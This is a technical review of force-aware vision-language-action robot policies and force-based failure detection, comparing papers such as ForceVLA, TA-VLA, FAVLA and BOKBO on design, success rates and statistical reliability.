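The most direct approach is to give the policy the wrench along with the camera images. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ForceVLA*, did this with π0, which has two parts. A VLM processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, turns the result into movements. ForceVLA adds a layer between them. The layer converts the six numbers of the wrench into a token, places it after the tokens from the VLM and lets all of them exchange information. A gating network then sends each token *x* to one of four small sub-networks:

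*y* = *x* + *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) *E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)

where *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is the sub-network that scores highest for that token and *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight. Engineers call this a mixture of experts. Nobody assigns the sub-networks their jobs, and any specialisation comes from training.

The five tasks were pumping a bottle, inserting a plug, inserting a USB drive, wiping a whiteboard and peeling a cucumber, with about 50 demonstrations each. The researchers ran 20 trials of the pumping and insertion tasks, 15 of peeling and 10 of wiping. ForceVLA's success rate averaged 60.5%, compared with 37.3% for π0 without force readings. Adding the raw readings to π0's other inputs raised its average only to 40.2%, and doing the same to a variant, π0-fast, lowered its average from 31.0% to 14.2%.

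Where the force readings enter the model also matters. In a separate comparison, the full design succeeded in 80% of trials, but a version with the mixture of experts placed before the VLM never succeeded. Yu and colleagues think the extra input disrupted what the VLM had learned from images and text.

The main results don't include force measurements in newtons. The closest measure is the average length of cucumber peel per stroke, because a long peel requires steady pressure. It was 14.1 cm for ForceVLA, 13.2 cm for π0 with raw force readings and 10.3 cm for π0 without them.

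Small numbers of trials limit what these comparisons can show. If two policies both have a true success rate of 50% and each gets *n* trials, then 95% of the time their measured rates will differ by less than about

1.96 × √(0.5/*n*)

The margin of error on the difference between two success rates can be as large as 31 percentage points with 20 trials each, and 14 points with 100 each. ForceVLA's 23-point lead over π0, from 85 trials each, is probably real. The 3-point difference between π0 with and without raw force could easily be chance.

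### Learning when force matters

Force readings are mostly noise before contact, but during an insertion they may be the only sign that a plug has jammed. *FR-VLA* (October 2026) trains a policy to determine when these readings should influence its actions.

Its VLM receives no force readings. From the images and the instruction, it estimates the probability that the robot is moving freely, approaching or in contact (some tasks omit the approach phase). A small network converts these probabilities, *p*, into a single number:

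*g* = *s* × (1 − *H*(*p*)/log *N*) × tanh(*M*(*p*))

Here *N* is the number of phases, *H*(*p*) measures how uncertain the phase estimate is, *M* is the learned network and *s* is a learned scale. When the phase estimate is as uncertain as possible, the middle factor is zero and so is *g*. Otherwise *g* can be positive or negative.

The action expert divides its attention among images, the instruction and force, and *g* changes force's share by multiplying force's weight by *e*<sup>*g*</sup>. If force would otherwise get 10% of the attention, a *g* of 1 raises this to about 23%, and a *g* of −1 lowers it to about 4%.

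The researchers labelled the demonstrations automatically to train the phase estimate. Roughly speaking, contact began when the force moved at least 5 N from its recent level for 0.3 seconds, and lasted until the final release. Brief gaps still counted as contact.

The tests of FR-VLA covered five tasks, one of which had two stages, on two robot arms. Over 20 trials of each of the six stages, FR-VLA had an average success rate of 58.3%, while the best of four other policies, which included ForceVLA, averaged 37.5%. Without the learned gate, FR-VLA fell to 35.0%. A simpler gate that opened whenever the measured force was large succeeded in 14 of 20 gear assemblies, compared with 18 for FR-VLA, but 20 trials are too few to show which gate is better.

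In one recording, the robot jammed a network plug twice and backed off each time. The measured force dropped almost to zero, but the gate kept attention on force until the plug was in. While the robot cleaned a curved surface, the gate suppressed force throughout the long steady contact. According to the paper, this is because a steady reading confirms contact but adds little to help choose the next action.

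That makes sense for finishing the job, but steady contact is also when an instruction like "wipe gently" would apply. The gate depends only on the estimated phase, so a word like "gently" could change the gate only by changing the model's estimate of whether the robot is touching something.

### Predicting torque

A policy can also learn from force by having to predict it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TA-VLA*, tried this on a two-armed robot with no force sensor. They estimated the torque at each joint from the electric current in its motor:

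*τ* = *k*<sub>t</sub> *i*

where *i* is the current and *k*<sub>t</sub> is a constant for that motor. Contact at the hand adds to these torques. For example, a 20 N push acting half a metre from a joint, at right angles to the arm, adds 10 N·m there. For the whole arm,

*τ*<sub>measured</sub> = *τ*<sub>model</sub> + *J*<sup>T</sup>*F*

Here *τ*<sub>model</sub> is the torque that the arm's own weight and motion require, *F* is the wrench at the hand, and the matrix *J*<sup>T</sup> converts that wrench into joint torques. The method saves the cost of a sensor, but poor calibration or a warming motor can distort the estimate.

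The researchers changed π0 in two ways. They gave the action expert a single token that summarises recent torques, and they added force supervision, with future torques as the target:

*L* = *L*<sub>action</sub> + *β* *L*<sub>torque</sub>

The weight *β* sets how much the torque errors count. The table gives successes out of 20 for each of the five tasks that involved forceful contact.

| Version of π0 | Button | Charger | USB | Unplugging | Door handle | Total of 100 |
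|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 23 |
| Torque input | 15 | 16 | 15 | 19 | 13 | 78 |
| Torque prediction | 11 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 12 | 64 |
| Both | 18 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 86 |

Both changes helped. Torque prediction alone nearly tripled the number of successes, even though that version received no torque readings while it worked. To predict the spike in torque when a plug seats, the model has to represent whether the plug is about to seat, which also helps it choose a movement. In Tabero's simulated grocery experiments, force supervision also improved performance more than touch input did.

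It is less certain that a policy benefits from having both changes. The version with both scored 8 points higher than the one with torque input alone, but chance could produce a gap of about 11 points at these success rates. The evidence is also weak for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that torque helps with ordinary tasks. In pouring, stacking cubes, pushing an object into position and opening a drawer, the unchanged π0 succeeded in 68 of 80 trials and the version with both changes in 70.

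### Correcting towards the predicted force

TA-VLA uses its predictions only to learn better movements. He, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FAWAM*, also use them while the robot acts. Their policy builds on a model that predicts how the camera images will change. About once a second, it outputs a series of movements and the wrench it expects at each moment. A small second network, the corrector, runs ten times a second and receives the difference

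*e* = *w*<sub>measured</sub> − *w*<sub>predicted</sub>

along with the planned movements. It proposes a change to the coming movements and a score for whether a change is needed, and the robot applies the change only if the score exceeds 0.8.

The researchers trained the main policy on 90 demonstrations per task. They then watched it work and took over through a force-feedback arm when contact went wrong. They used 20 such episodes per task to train the corrector to predict the difference between the person's command and the policy's.

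The tasks were erasing a whiteboard, peeling a cucumber, tipping up a sand-filled box and wiping a vase, with 20 trials each.

| Policy | Without corrector | With corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Same policy without force | 48.75% | 53.75% |
| TA-VLA | 63.75% | 76.25% |
| FAWAM | 73.75% | 85.00% |

The abstract reports that FAWAM beats earlier force-aware policies by 21.25 percentage points, but those policies had no corrector. With a corrector trained on the same number of human interventions, TA-VLA comes within 8.75 points, succeeding 61 times out of 80 to FAWAM's 68. That difference is too small to show which policy is better.

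The corrector's value is clearest when something moves unexpectedly. During the task, He and colleagues tilted the board, changed the height of the cucumber or disturbed the other objects. The robot succeeded in 3 of 20 trials without the corrector and 16 of 20 with it, though five trials of each disturbance are too few to show much about any one task.

However, these corrections compare the measured force with the force the model predicts, and the model learned to make that prediction from demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrators wiped with about 8 N and a user wants 4 N. If the robot predicts 8 N and measures 8 N, the difference is zero, so the corrector doesn't lower the force.

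### Force at a faster rate than vision

Contact force can change faster than large models can respond. If a policy updates its plan 13.5 times a second and the commanded position advances at 0.1 m/s, that position moves 7.4 mm between updates. Against a hard surface, with a controller stiffness of 2,000 N/m, this movement adds about 15 N of force before the policy can react. At 25.8 updates a second, it adds about 8 N.

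Those two rates are the range of the policy that Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *FAVLA*. The VLM takes about 47 milliseconds to run and the action expert only 27, so the action expert can run several times on fresh force readings while it reuses the VLM's last output. The VLM also predicts how much the force is about to vary, as a number *ν* between 0 and 1, and this sets how often the action expert runs per cycle:

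*n* = max(1, ⌈4*ν*⌉)

The brackets mean rounding up, so a prediction of 0.6 gives three runs. A learned gate in each layer of the action expert also sets how much the latest force readings count.

The researchers tested USB insertion, gear assembly, flipping a cardboard box upright, board wiping and cucumber peeling, with 20 to 30 trials each. FAVLA averaged 88.8%, ForceVLA 69.6% and π0 43.1%. They also measured peak contact force in two tasks with fragile parts, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons of force between policies.

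| Policy | Average peak in gear assembly (N) | Average peak in box flipping (N) |
|---|---|---|
| FAVLA | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| ForceVLA | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| π0 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| TA-VLA | 13.5 | 11.0 |

A policy that receives force readings doesn't necessarily push more lightly. TA-VLA hit the gears slightly harder than π0, which had no force input. The table doesn't show how much the peaks varied between trials, so we can't tell whether small differences, such as 10.9 against 11.0 N, are real.

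The faster updates explain only part of FAVLA's low peak force on the gears. When Li and colleagues added the design's parts one at a time, the faster updates lowered the peak from 13.6 to 12.0 N, and the learned gates then lowered it to 7.6 N. They observed that the gates improved the robot's aim, so the loose gear hit the base less often. Much of the reduction therefore came from fewer misses rather than softer pressing. With the gates in place, going from one run per cycle to the adaptive rate still lowered the peak from 9.2 to 7.6 N on the gears and from 14.1 to 10.9 N on the box.

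The low force also depended on familiar parts. With a smaller gear that the model had never handled, peak force rose to 13.6 N and the success rate fell from 90% to 60%.

### Force as a command

All these policies output movements, so force is set only indirectly, by where the hand tries to go. *ForceVLA2* outputs a target wrench (force and torque) as well as a movement, and a controller regulates both. *Foca-VLA*, a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, is the same work under another name. The two abstracts give the same results, and the appendix of *ForceVLA2* calls the model Foca-VLA.

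An argument in that appendix explains why the extra output matters. Under position control, the force is

*f* = Φ(*x*, *v*, *θ*)

where *x* and *v* are the position and speed of the hand and *θ* stands for the unknown properties of whatever it touches. A policy that commands only *x* can't set *f* independently. The paper suggests that commanding force as well lets the robot reach combinations that were out of reach before. Along any one direction, though, the object still ties the two together, so a robot that fixes the force has to accept whatever position results. This is often the better choice. If a bottle sinks 5 mm during a press, position control at 2,000 N/m loses 10 N, while a force controller follows the bottle down and restores the target.

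The researchers recorded 1,000 demonstrations of five tasks and ran 20 trials of each. ForceVLA2 succeeded in 66% of trials, ForceVLA in 35%, π0.5 (a successor to π0) in 31% and π0 in 18%. The largest gain was in assembling gears, where ForceVLA2 succeeded in 14 trials and ForceVLA in 2.

On pressing a bottle, the task closest to "press the lid", the two policies scored 16 and 14, too small a difference to show which is better. Without the force input to its mixture of experts, ForceVLA2 scored 17 on that task and also did slightly better at cleaning a board. The researchers suggest that these tasks need only one switch from position to force control, so the extra force signal may just disturb the policy.

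The model also takes "force prompts". Each prompt names the current step of the task, rather than specifying a force such as 10 N. The model estimates its progress through the step and moves to the next prompt when the estimate passes a threshold. Adding only these prompts to π0 raised success from 18% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance even with 100 trials.

### Inferring force without a sensor

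Most robots have no force sensor at the wrist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FD-VLA*, used one only during training. Their model learns to produce a force token from the camera images and the state of the robot, and training minimises

*L*<sub>dist</sub> = ‖*f*<sub>predicted</sub> − *f*<sub>actual</sub>‖²

where *f*<sub>actual</sub> is a token computed from the real sensor reading. At run time the policy uses the predicted token and needs no sensor.

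The policy succeeded in 61.1% of 90 trials, 30 each of inserting a plug, cleaning a whiteboard and pressing an emergency button. SmolVLA, the model it was built on, succeeded in 23.3% without force data and 38.9% with raw force readings. The much larger π0 succeeded in 46.7% with force data.

Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the module's learned starting token with the real sensor reading, and the success rate fell to 51.1%. They call it surprising that the inferred force did better, and suggest that the real signal is too noisy. But the difference between 55 and 46 successes out of 90 could be due to chance, and the two versions tied on the plug. The safer conclusion is that the module helped and removing the sensor did no detectable harm.

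The policy may still have had no estimate of the force in newtons. The token is a list of numbers with no units, and the experiments measure success rather than the accuracy of the inferred force. When Tristram and colleagues looked for force inside vision models, they could usually detect contact but hardly ever the amount of force. Detecting that contact has begun may be enough to seat a plug.

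The module also doesn't receive the instruction, so "press gently" and "press hard" would produce the same force token for the same images and robot state. The rest of the policy does receive the words.

### Stiffness chosen by a VLM

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* keeps the VLA model's movements but changes how stiffly the robot carries them out. A VLM uses the task description, camera images and force readings to classify the robot as moving freely, approaching, in contact or retreating. It then sets a stiffness for each of three directions. Its prompt specifies the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact, with less stiffness along the direction of movement than across it.

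The VLM is far too slow to catch a collision. The paper gives its update interval as about half a second in one place and about a second in another. A separate rule therefore runs 1,000 times a second and multiplies the stiffness by a factor *α*:

*K* = *α* *K*<sub>VLM</sub>, with 0.2 ≤ *α* ≤ 1

The factor *α* falls when the measured force passes a safe threshold. If the commanded position lies 40 mm beyond a hard surface and the VLM has set the stiffness to 1,000 N/m, the steady force would be 40 N. With *α* at 0.2, the force drops to 8 N.

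The researchers tested eight simulated tasks, such as opening drawers and inserting a peg, with three VLA models. A trial ended in failure if the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row. Average success was 9.86% for the VLA models alone and 17.29% with the adaptor. The paper doesn't give the number of trials behind these figures, so readers can't judge how much of the gain is due to chance. It also doesn't separate the effect of the VLM's choice of stiffness from that of the fast rule, which might prevent many violations on its own.

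On a real arm, the system used a stiffness of 400 to 600 (presumably in N/m) to wipe a whiteboard and 800 to 1,000 to push a 3 kg box. The force stayed within the limit in the recordings shown, but the paper gives no success rates for the real robot.

The 30 N cut-off applied to every task and every object. A limit like this keeps the robot from pushing dangerously hard, but it allows any lower force, so the robot can't use it to choose between 3 N and 25 N.

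### Comparing the policies

The success rates of 66%, 85% and 88.8% aren't comparable, because each group chose its own tasks and robots. ForceVLA provides a rough check, since several groups trained and tested it themselves.

| Tested by | π0 or π0.5, without force | ForceVLA | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 37.3% | 60.5% | n/a |
| *ForceVLA2* | 18% and 31% | 35% | 66% |
| Li and colleagues | 43.1% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
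| He and colleagues | 47.5% | 63.75% | 85% |

ForceVLA's scores range from 35% to 69.6%, a wider spread than the gap between the new policies. But it beat the policies without force in every test, including two by independent groups. Together, these results are better evidence that force input helps robots finish contact tasks than those of any one paper.

### Did the instruction ever change the force?

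None of these eight studies used instructions that asked for different amounts of force in the same task. The researchers varied object positions, table height and board tilt instead. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their five tasks, so the instruction was constant for each model and, by the inequality from the LangForce paper, the model could learn nothing from it.

These policies therefore learned the forces in their demonstrations. If the demonstrators wiped the vase with about 10 N, the robot will tend to do the same, and adding "gently" to the instruction introduces a word that its training examples never paired with a lighter touch. The success rates don't measure how such a policy would respond to words that call for different amounts of force. Tactile-VLA and Tabero could test that only because their training data paired words with different forces.

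The force that demonstrators use depends partly on what they can sense, so it isn't a neutral default either. For ForceVLA2 and FAWAM, operators used devices that pushed back against their hands. For FAVLA, they wore headphones that played a tone for each direction of force, louder as the force increased. Zhao and colleagues had operators steer with a 3D mouse and follow a fixed protocol. The protocol makes demonstrations consistent but removes the variation a model could use to learn a range of forces.

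A force sensor settles how hard to push when the object determines the force needed. For example, a robot that measures force can discover a door's resistance by pushing it. All five of TA-VLA's forceful tasks are like this, because a button, socket or door handle gives a physical sign when the robot has pushed, pulled or turned it enough. Wiping, peeling and pressing dough can each be done with a range of forces. More sensing can show the robot how much force it is using, but the choice between 4 N and 8 N has to come from the instruction, knowledge of the object or the user.

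### Control before obedience

A defender of this research could reply that a robot needs good contact control to obey any force word. Suppose "gently" means 5 N and "firmly" means 10 N. If the robot's actual force varies around its target with a standard deviation of 5 N, a gentle wipe will be harder than a firm one about a quarter of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 N, this will happen in about one in 5,000 pairs of wipes. A robot whose force varies as much as in the first case can't obey the words reliably, even if it interprets them correctly.

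The reply is right, and the experiments partly support it. Without its corrector, FAWAM jammed when the board tilted, and a policy that jams can't hold a gentle force on that board. In Tacinf, switching off force feedback cut the blackboard-wiping score to zero.

But these studies mostly measure whether the robot finished the task, which is only loosely related to whether it held a chosen force. FAVLA comes closest to measuring force control because it reports peak forces. Those show whether a policy avoids hard impacts, not how close it comes to a target force, and a very low peak would be a fault in a robot asked to scrub.

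Engineers could adapt some of these designs to words like "gently" more easily than others. ForceVLA2 already outputs a wrench, so they could record each task at two force levels, label the recordings "gently" and "firmly", and train the same network on them. FAWAM's predicted wrench would have to change with the wording, or its corrector might undo what the user asked for. CompliantVLA-adaptor needs no new training for a first test, because its VLM already takes the task description as input. Engineers could add "gently" to "wipe the whiteboard" and record whether the stiffness and the measured force go down.

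## How can a robot tell, while acting, that the force is wrong?

A robot that starts a task with the wrong force can often tell from how the object responds. For example, a screw stops turning freely, a lid snaps shut, or chalk stays on the board. These signs are clearest when an action has a definite end.

### Tightening: torque and angle

While a screw turns freely, the torque stays low and fairly steady, because the driver has only friction to overcome. Once the head touches the surface, the torque climbs with every degree of turn. If the driver keeps going, the thread fails and the torque falls. The robot should stop while the torque is climbing, before the thread fails.

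In *Haptics of Screwing and Unscrewing for its Application in Smart Factories* (2018), a robot drove a screw into a piece of plastic. Early in the run, torque dropped sharply when the driver slipped out of the screw head, and the program correctly responded by pressing harder. The screw head touched the plastic after 40 seconds, and the torque rose quickly. About three seconds later the driver began to slip, and the robot then overturned the thread because its program had no torque limit. Once the screw is seated, a drop in torque can mean that the thread is failing, so the robot has to detect which stage it has reached.

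The simplest stopping rule is a target torque. The controller in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) turns a bolt at constant speed until the measured torque reaches the target. *PyScrew* (2025), a collection of industrial screwdriving data, describes a program that uses different torque values in each phase, for screws that cut their own thread in plastic. While the screw is going in, torque may not exceed 1.2 N·m. The driver then slows to 200 turns a minute to tighten to 1.1 N·m, and finally to 40 turns a minute to reach 1.4 N·m. A reading of 1.3 N·m therefore indicates a fault while the screw is going in, but in the last phase it means the screw is not yet tight enough.

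The low final speed makes the stop more precise. Suppose the torque rises by 0.02 N·m per degree after seating and the driver takes 10 milliseconds to stop. At 200 turns a minute, the driver turns another 12 degrees and overshoots by 0.24 N·m. At 40 turns a minute, it overshoots by about 0.05 N·m.

An upper torque limit alone can't detect a loose cap. If a bottle seals at 1.5 N·m and its thread strips at 4 N·m, a robot that stops at 0.5 N·m stays within the limit but leaves the bottle leaking. The robot also needs a minimum torque to reach before it treats the cap as closed. However, friction elsewhere can produce that torque before the cap is tight. In the nut-threading trials of *Autonomous Industrial Assembly using Force, Torque, and RGB-D sensing* (2020), the robot's fingers occasionally rubbed against the base plate, causing enough friction to reach the stopping torque.

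Measuring the angle as well separates most of these cases:

| Torque | Angle turned | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target | As expected | The screw or cap is tight |
| Reaches the target | Too small | Crossed thread, jam or rubbing fingers |
| Never reaches the target | Too large | Missing or stripped thread |
| Rises, then falls | Past the seating point | The thread is failing or the driver is slipping |

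The *PyScrew* program includes a check of this kind, aborting any run that passes 2,000 degrees in total.

### Buttons, lids and eggs

When a finger presses a button, the force rises until the switch gives, drops suddenly, and rises again if the finger pushes the button against its base. A snap-on lid behaves similarly. The robot should stop at the drop, which it can detect by comparing the current force with the highest so far:

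*F*<sub>max</sub> − *F* ≥ Δ

If Δ is 5 N, the robot stops when the force on the lid rises to 30 N and then falls to 12 N, but not when it wobbles by 2 N on the way up. The force also drops if a finger slides off the edge of the lid, so the robot should check that the hand moved down rather than sideways.

In *Dual-Arm Construction Robot for Automatic Fixation of Structural Parts to Concrete Surfaces* (2024), the robot uses a drop in force to detect that a socket has fitted over a nut. It pushes the socket against the nut until the force reaches 50 N, then twists it quickly back and forth. When the socket slips over the nut, a spring extends and the force suddenly falls, so the robot starts tightening.

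The force on an eggshell also rises steeply and then drops sharply, but nothing solid underneath stops the hand. If the shell cracks at 30 N under position control with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the commanded position is 15 mm beyond the hand, and the controller drives the hand towards it, into the yolk. Holding the command still doesn't prevent this, so the robot has to move the commanded position back to where the hand is. The hand can travel further at a lower stiffness, because at 200 N/m the commanded position has to be 150 mm ahead to produce the same 30 N. Low stiffness protects an object from a misplaced push, but it is a poor choice for breaking through something.

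### Counting clicks from past force

A robot can't always tell from the present moment alone whether it has done what an instruction asked. After one press of a button, the scene looks just as it did before, so a robot told to press twice needs to remember the first click. *FM-VLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory of past force to the VLA model π0.5 for this purpose.

The system first smooths the readings from the wrist sensor:

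*s*<sub>*t*</sub> = *α* *f*<sub>*t*</sub> + (1 − *α*) *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

where *f*<sub>*t*</sub> is the new reading and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> the smoothed one. A small *α* removes more noise but responds more slowly. A separate network then compresses the whole history since the start of the task into eight tokens. The researchers trained this network to reconstruct the original readings from the tokens, so the tokens have to preserve the timing and size of past contacts. During this training they put up to ten seconds of random noise in front of each recording, because the network could otherwise have used the recording's length as a clue to progress. The part of the model that generates movements receives the eight tokens along with a summary of the last second of joint positions.

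The tests had 18 trials per task. In one task, the robot had to find a block under one of two identical cups without checking a cup twice. In the others, it had to press a button or wipe a bowl exactly one, two or three times. A press counted only if the button clicked.

| Policy | Cups | Button | Wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no memory | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| TA-VLA, last 0.9 seconds of force | 9 | 2 | 1 |
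| Memory of past images | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Past force only | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Recent joint positions only | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| FM-VLA, both | 18 | 13 | 14 |

FM-VLA's lead over the image memory is larger than chance would likely explain on the button task, but not on the wiping task. The force memory also adds less delay, about 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 39 to 129 for the image memory, depending on how many frames it keeps.

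A robot with such a memory could notice that a tap was too soft to click and press again. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how hard the robot pressed. Their policy counts events, so a press at five times the necessary force would still count as one click.

### Pressing harder after a failed wipe

Wiping a board produces no click to signal success. If a robot wipes too lightly, the force reading is steady but the board stays dirty, so the robot has to consider both to tell that the force is wrong. The reasoning variant of *Tactile-VLA* does this in words. At fixed intervals, the model states whether the board is clean. If it isn't, the model uses the touch readings to work out which force was wrong (grip, downward pressure or sideways drag) and writes itself a new instruction, such as to wipe again with more downward force.

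The training data were 100 successful and 100 failed wipes of a whiteboard. Each failure came with a short explanation, for example that the force was too light and the next attempt should use 5 N. The robot then had to wipe a blackboard, which it had never seen. Its first attempt, at 3.5 N, left the chalk in place. It concluded that the force was too low, raised it to 6.7 N and wiped the board clean.

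| Model | Whiteboard | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 40% | 0% |
| π0-fast | 45% | 0% |
| Tactile-VLA | 80% | 15% |
| Tactile-VLA with reasoning | 75% | 80% |

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but a 65-point gap on the blackboard is hard to attribute to chance unless there were very few. The model also used more force than the 5 N of its whiteboard attempts, so it wasn't repeating a familiar force.

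It is less clear how much the reasoning about touch contributed. The paper illustrates it with the conclusion "Shear force should be larger, while normal force is sufficient". But when an eraser slides, the shear force is the normal force multiplied by the friction coefficient, so the robot can increase it only by pressing harder. The diagnosis was odd, even if it led to the right remedy. A much simpler rule, which raised the force by half whenever marks remained, would have increased it from 3.5 N to 5.3 N and then 7.9 N. Comparing this rule with the model's reasoning would show whether the robot needs a diagnosis of the failure or only has to detect it.

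Either method needs an upper limit on force. Without one, a robot that presses harder after every failure will keep increasing the force when the marks are scratches rather than chalk, because wiping can't remove scratches.

### Where to set the upper limit

Engineers can set the force limit for each task from the forces people used when they demonstrated it, instead of using one fixed limit for every task, like the 30 N cut-off in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*.

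Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, did this for ten simulated tasks in which a robot picks up a grocery item and puts it down. They replayed 50 demonstrations of each task, recorded the highest force in each one and set

*F*<sub>limit</sub> = max(50 N, *P*<sub>99</sub> + 10 N)

where *P*<sub>99</sub> is the 99th percentile of those peaks.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are 25 demonstrations, and the two highest peaks are 58 N and 62 N. With the usual way of interpolating percentiles, *P*<sub>99</sub> lies 76% of the way from the second-highest peak to the highest:

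58 + 0.76 × (62 − 58) = 61 N

Adding 10 N gives 71 N, which is above the 50 N minimum, so the limit is 71 N. If the two highest peaks were 33 N and 35 N, the formula would give 44.5 N, so the limit would be 50 N. With this few demonstrations, the result depends almost entirely on the highest peak. If the person who reached 62 N had bumped the table and reached 120 N, the limit would be 115 N.

Singh and colleagues adopted this rule because a single limit of 50 N didn't work. Demonstrators exceeded that limit in 92% of the butter recordings and 22% of the tomato sauce recordings, and 45% of the robot's candidate actions counted as unsafe under it. With limits taken from the demonstrations, which ranged from 50 N for cream cheese to 260 N for butter, the unsafe share fell to 8.6%.

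These limits describe normal forces, which may differ from safe ones. Demonstrators peaked at about 28 N with the cream cheese, yet the robot is allowed up to 50 N. The 260 N for butter would be alarming in a kitchen, but part of it may not come from the grip, because the simulator records the largest force at any contact in the scene. Nobody tested how much force would break the items.

### How BOKBO declines to act

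BOKBO uses these limits to decide whether the robot should act at all. It builds on a common way of improving VLA models, in which the system generates several candidate actions and carries out the one that scores best. In the main experiments there were eight candidates, made by adding random noise to the model's own action *a*<sub>0</sub>:

*a*<sub>*k*</sub> = *a*<sub>0</sub> + *σ* *ξ*<sub>*k*</sub>

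Here *ξ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the noise and *σ*, between 0.02 and 0.20, sets its size. If all eight candidates would crush the object, choosing the best of them doesn't help. BOKBO therefore adds the option of doing none of them.

A small network predicts how likely the chosen action is to exceed the force limit. Its inputs are features from two cameras, the state of the robot, the identity of the task, and the candidate action with its difference from *a*<sub>0</sub>. The robot acts only if the predicted risk is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers take *n* past decisions that the network didn't train on, and whose outcomes they know. They choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies

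(unsafe actions carried out) / *n* ≤ *ε* − 1/(*n* + 1)

where *ε* is the acceptable rate. With *ε* at 5% and 375 decisions, the right-hand side is 4.7%, so the threshold may let through at most 17 unsafe actions. The term 1/(*n* + 1) allows for the next decision, whose outcome is still unknown. This approach is called conformal risk control, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It does assume that future decisions come from the same mix of situations as the past ones.

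The formula guarantees less than the paper's theorem states. It divides by all *n* decisions, including those in which the robot declined to act, so it limits how often the robot both acts and does harm, averaged over many repetitions of the calibration. The theorem states that at most 5% of the actions *carried out* are unsafe. But 5% of all decisions could be 6.25% of the robot's actions if it acts 80% of the time, or half of them if it acts 10% of the time.

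The stronger bound usually held across many random splits of the data. The unsafe share of executed actions stayed within 5% in 86% of the splits, or 94% with five times as much data. With the larger dataset, BOKBO lowered that share from 8.6% to 3.1% and acted in 80% of cases. A threshold chosen on separate data without a guarantee did almost as well on average, at 3.4%, but its results varied more. Reported task success rose from 68% to 71%, presumably counting only the attempts the robot made, since declining to act can't turn a failure into a success.

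A single threshold protected some tasks less than others. For ketchup, the 5% bound held in only 71% of divisions. With a separate threshold for each task, the bound held in at least 93% of divisions for every task, but this requires at least 19 past decisions per task. The protection also weakened outside familiar conditions. With *σ* at 0.25, just beyond the calibrated range, 8.7% of executed actions were unsafe, about the same as without BOKBO.

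BOKBO uses force only in the labels that train its network. At run time, the network predicts from images and planned movements whether an action will exceed the force limit, without reading a force sensor. All the experiments were in simulation, and Singh and colleagues propose running a real force monitor alongside the network on a physical robot.

### Comparing a run with normal ones

A force can be wrong without crossing a fixed limit. Ten newtons may be normal at the end of an insertion but a sign of trouble at the start. A robot can detect this by comparing the whole force trace with the usual one. FAWAM's corrector, for instance, compares the measured wrench (force and torque) with a predicted one.

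Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, trained a network only on normal runs. The network compresses a short stretch of position, speed and force readings and then tries to reconstruct it. It does this well for patterns like those in its training and badly for others. The detector averages the error for each signal *i* over the stretch *w*:

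*L*<sub>*i*</sub>(*w*) = (1/*T*) Σ |*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>|

where *x*′ is the reconstruction and *T* the number of readings. It raises an alarm when *L*<sub>*i*</sub> exceeds the largest value from a separate set of normal runs, so engineers don't have to imagine every possible fault.

The researchers measured how often the detector gave a faulty moment a higher score than a normal one; guessing would give a rate of 0.5. In a screwdriving task, the rate was 0.96 for a blocked hole and 0.97 for a driver that missed the hole, both of which produce an unusual push. The rate was lower when resistance was missing, at 0.84 for a hole without a thread and 0.52 for a missing screw. The inputs listed for the detector include force but not torque, which would show most directly that a screw isn't tightening.

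Faults were harder to detect in polishing. The detector scored 0.93 when a person knocked the robot's wrist, but only 0.14 for the wrong sandpaper and 0.37 for a slightly displaced part. A score below 0.5 means that the detector rated the faulty runs as more normal than the normal ones. Grambow and colleagues explain that force varies a lot in ordinary polishing, which hides small errors. Pressing a little too hard during a wipe would probably be hard to detect for the same reason. The detector also raised false alarms when the robot started from a different position.

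### Signals inside the model

A VLA model's internal activity may also indicate that something is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to estimate the chance of failure from the activity in the model's last layer. In one version, the scores for each moment add up to a running total *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the detector raises an alarm when

*s*<sub>*t*</sub> > *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *h*<sub>*t*</sub>

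Here *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average score of successful runs at that moment and *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is a margin, which comes from a method related to BOKBO's. The guarantee covers a different mistake than BOKBO's does. It limits how many successful runs set off a false alarm, but not how many failures the detector misses.

On simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, the detector averaged 78 out of 100 at separating failures from successes, where guessing gives 50. The paper also tested measures of the model's uncertainty. Generating ten actions and measuring how much they differed scored 71, and using the probabilities the model assigned to its own outputs scored 62 at best. On a real robot with 13 tasks, no method scored above 64 on new tasks.

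BOKBO's experiments suggest why uncertainty is a poor guide to force. Singh and colleagues tested the model's confidence and the disagreement between candidates as substitutes for their trained network. Both correlated at 0.98 with *σ*, the amount of noise they had added, and almost not at all with whether the action exceeded the force limit. When the candidates varied because of the model's own random choices instead of added noise, the correlations with unsafe force rose to about 0.2 in magnitude, compared with 0.4 for the trained network.

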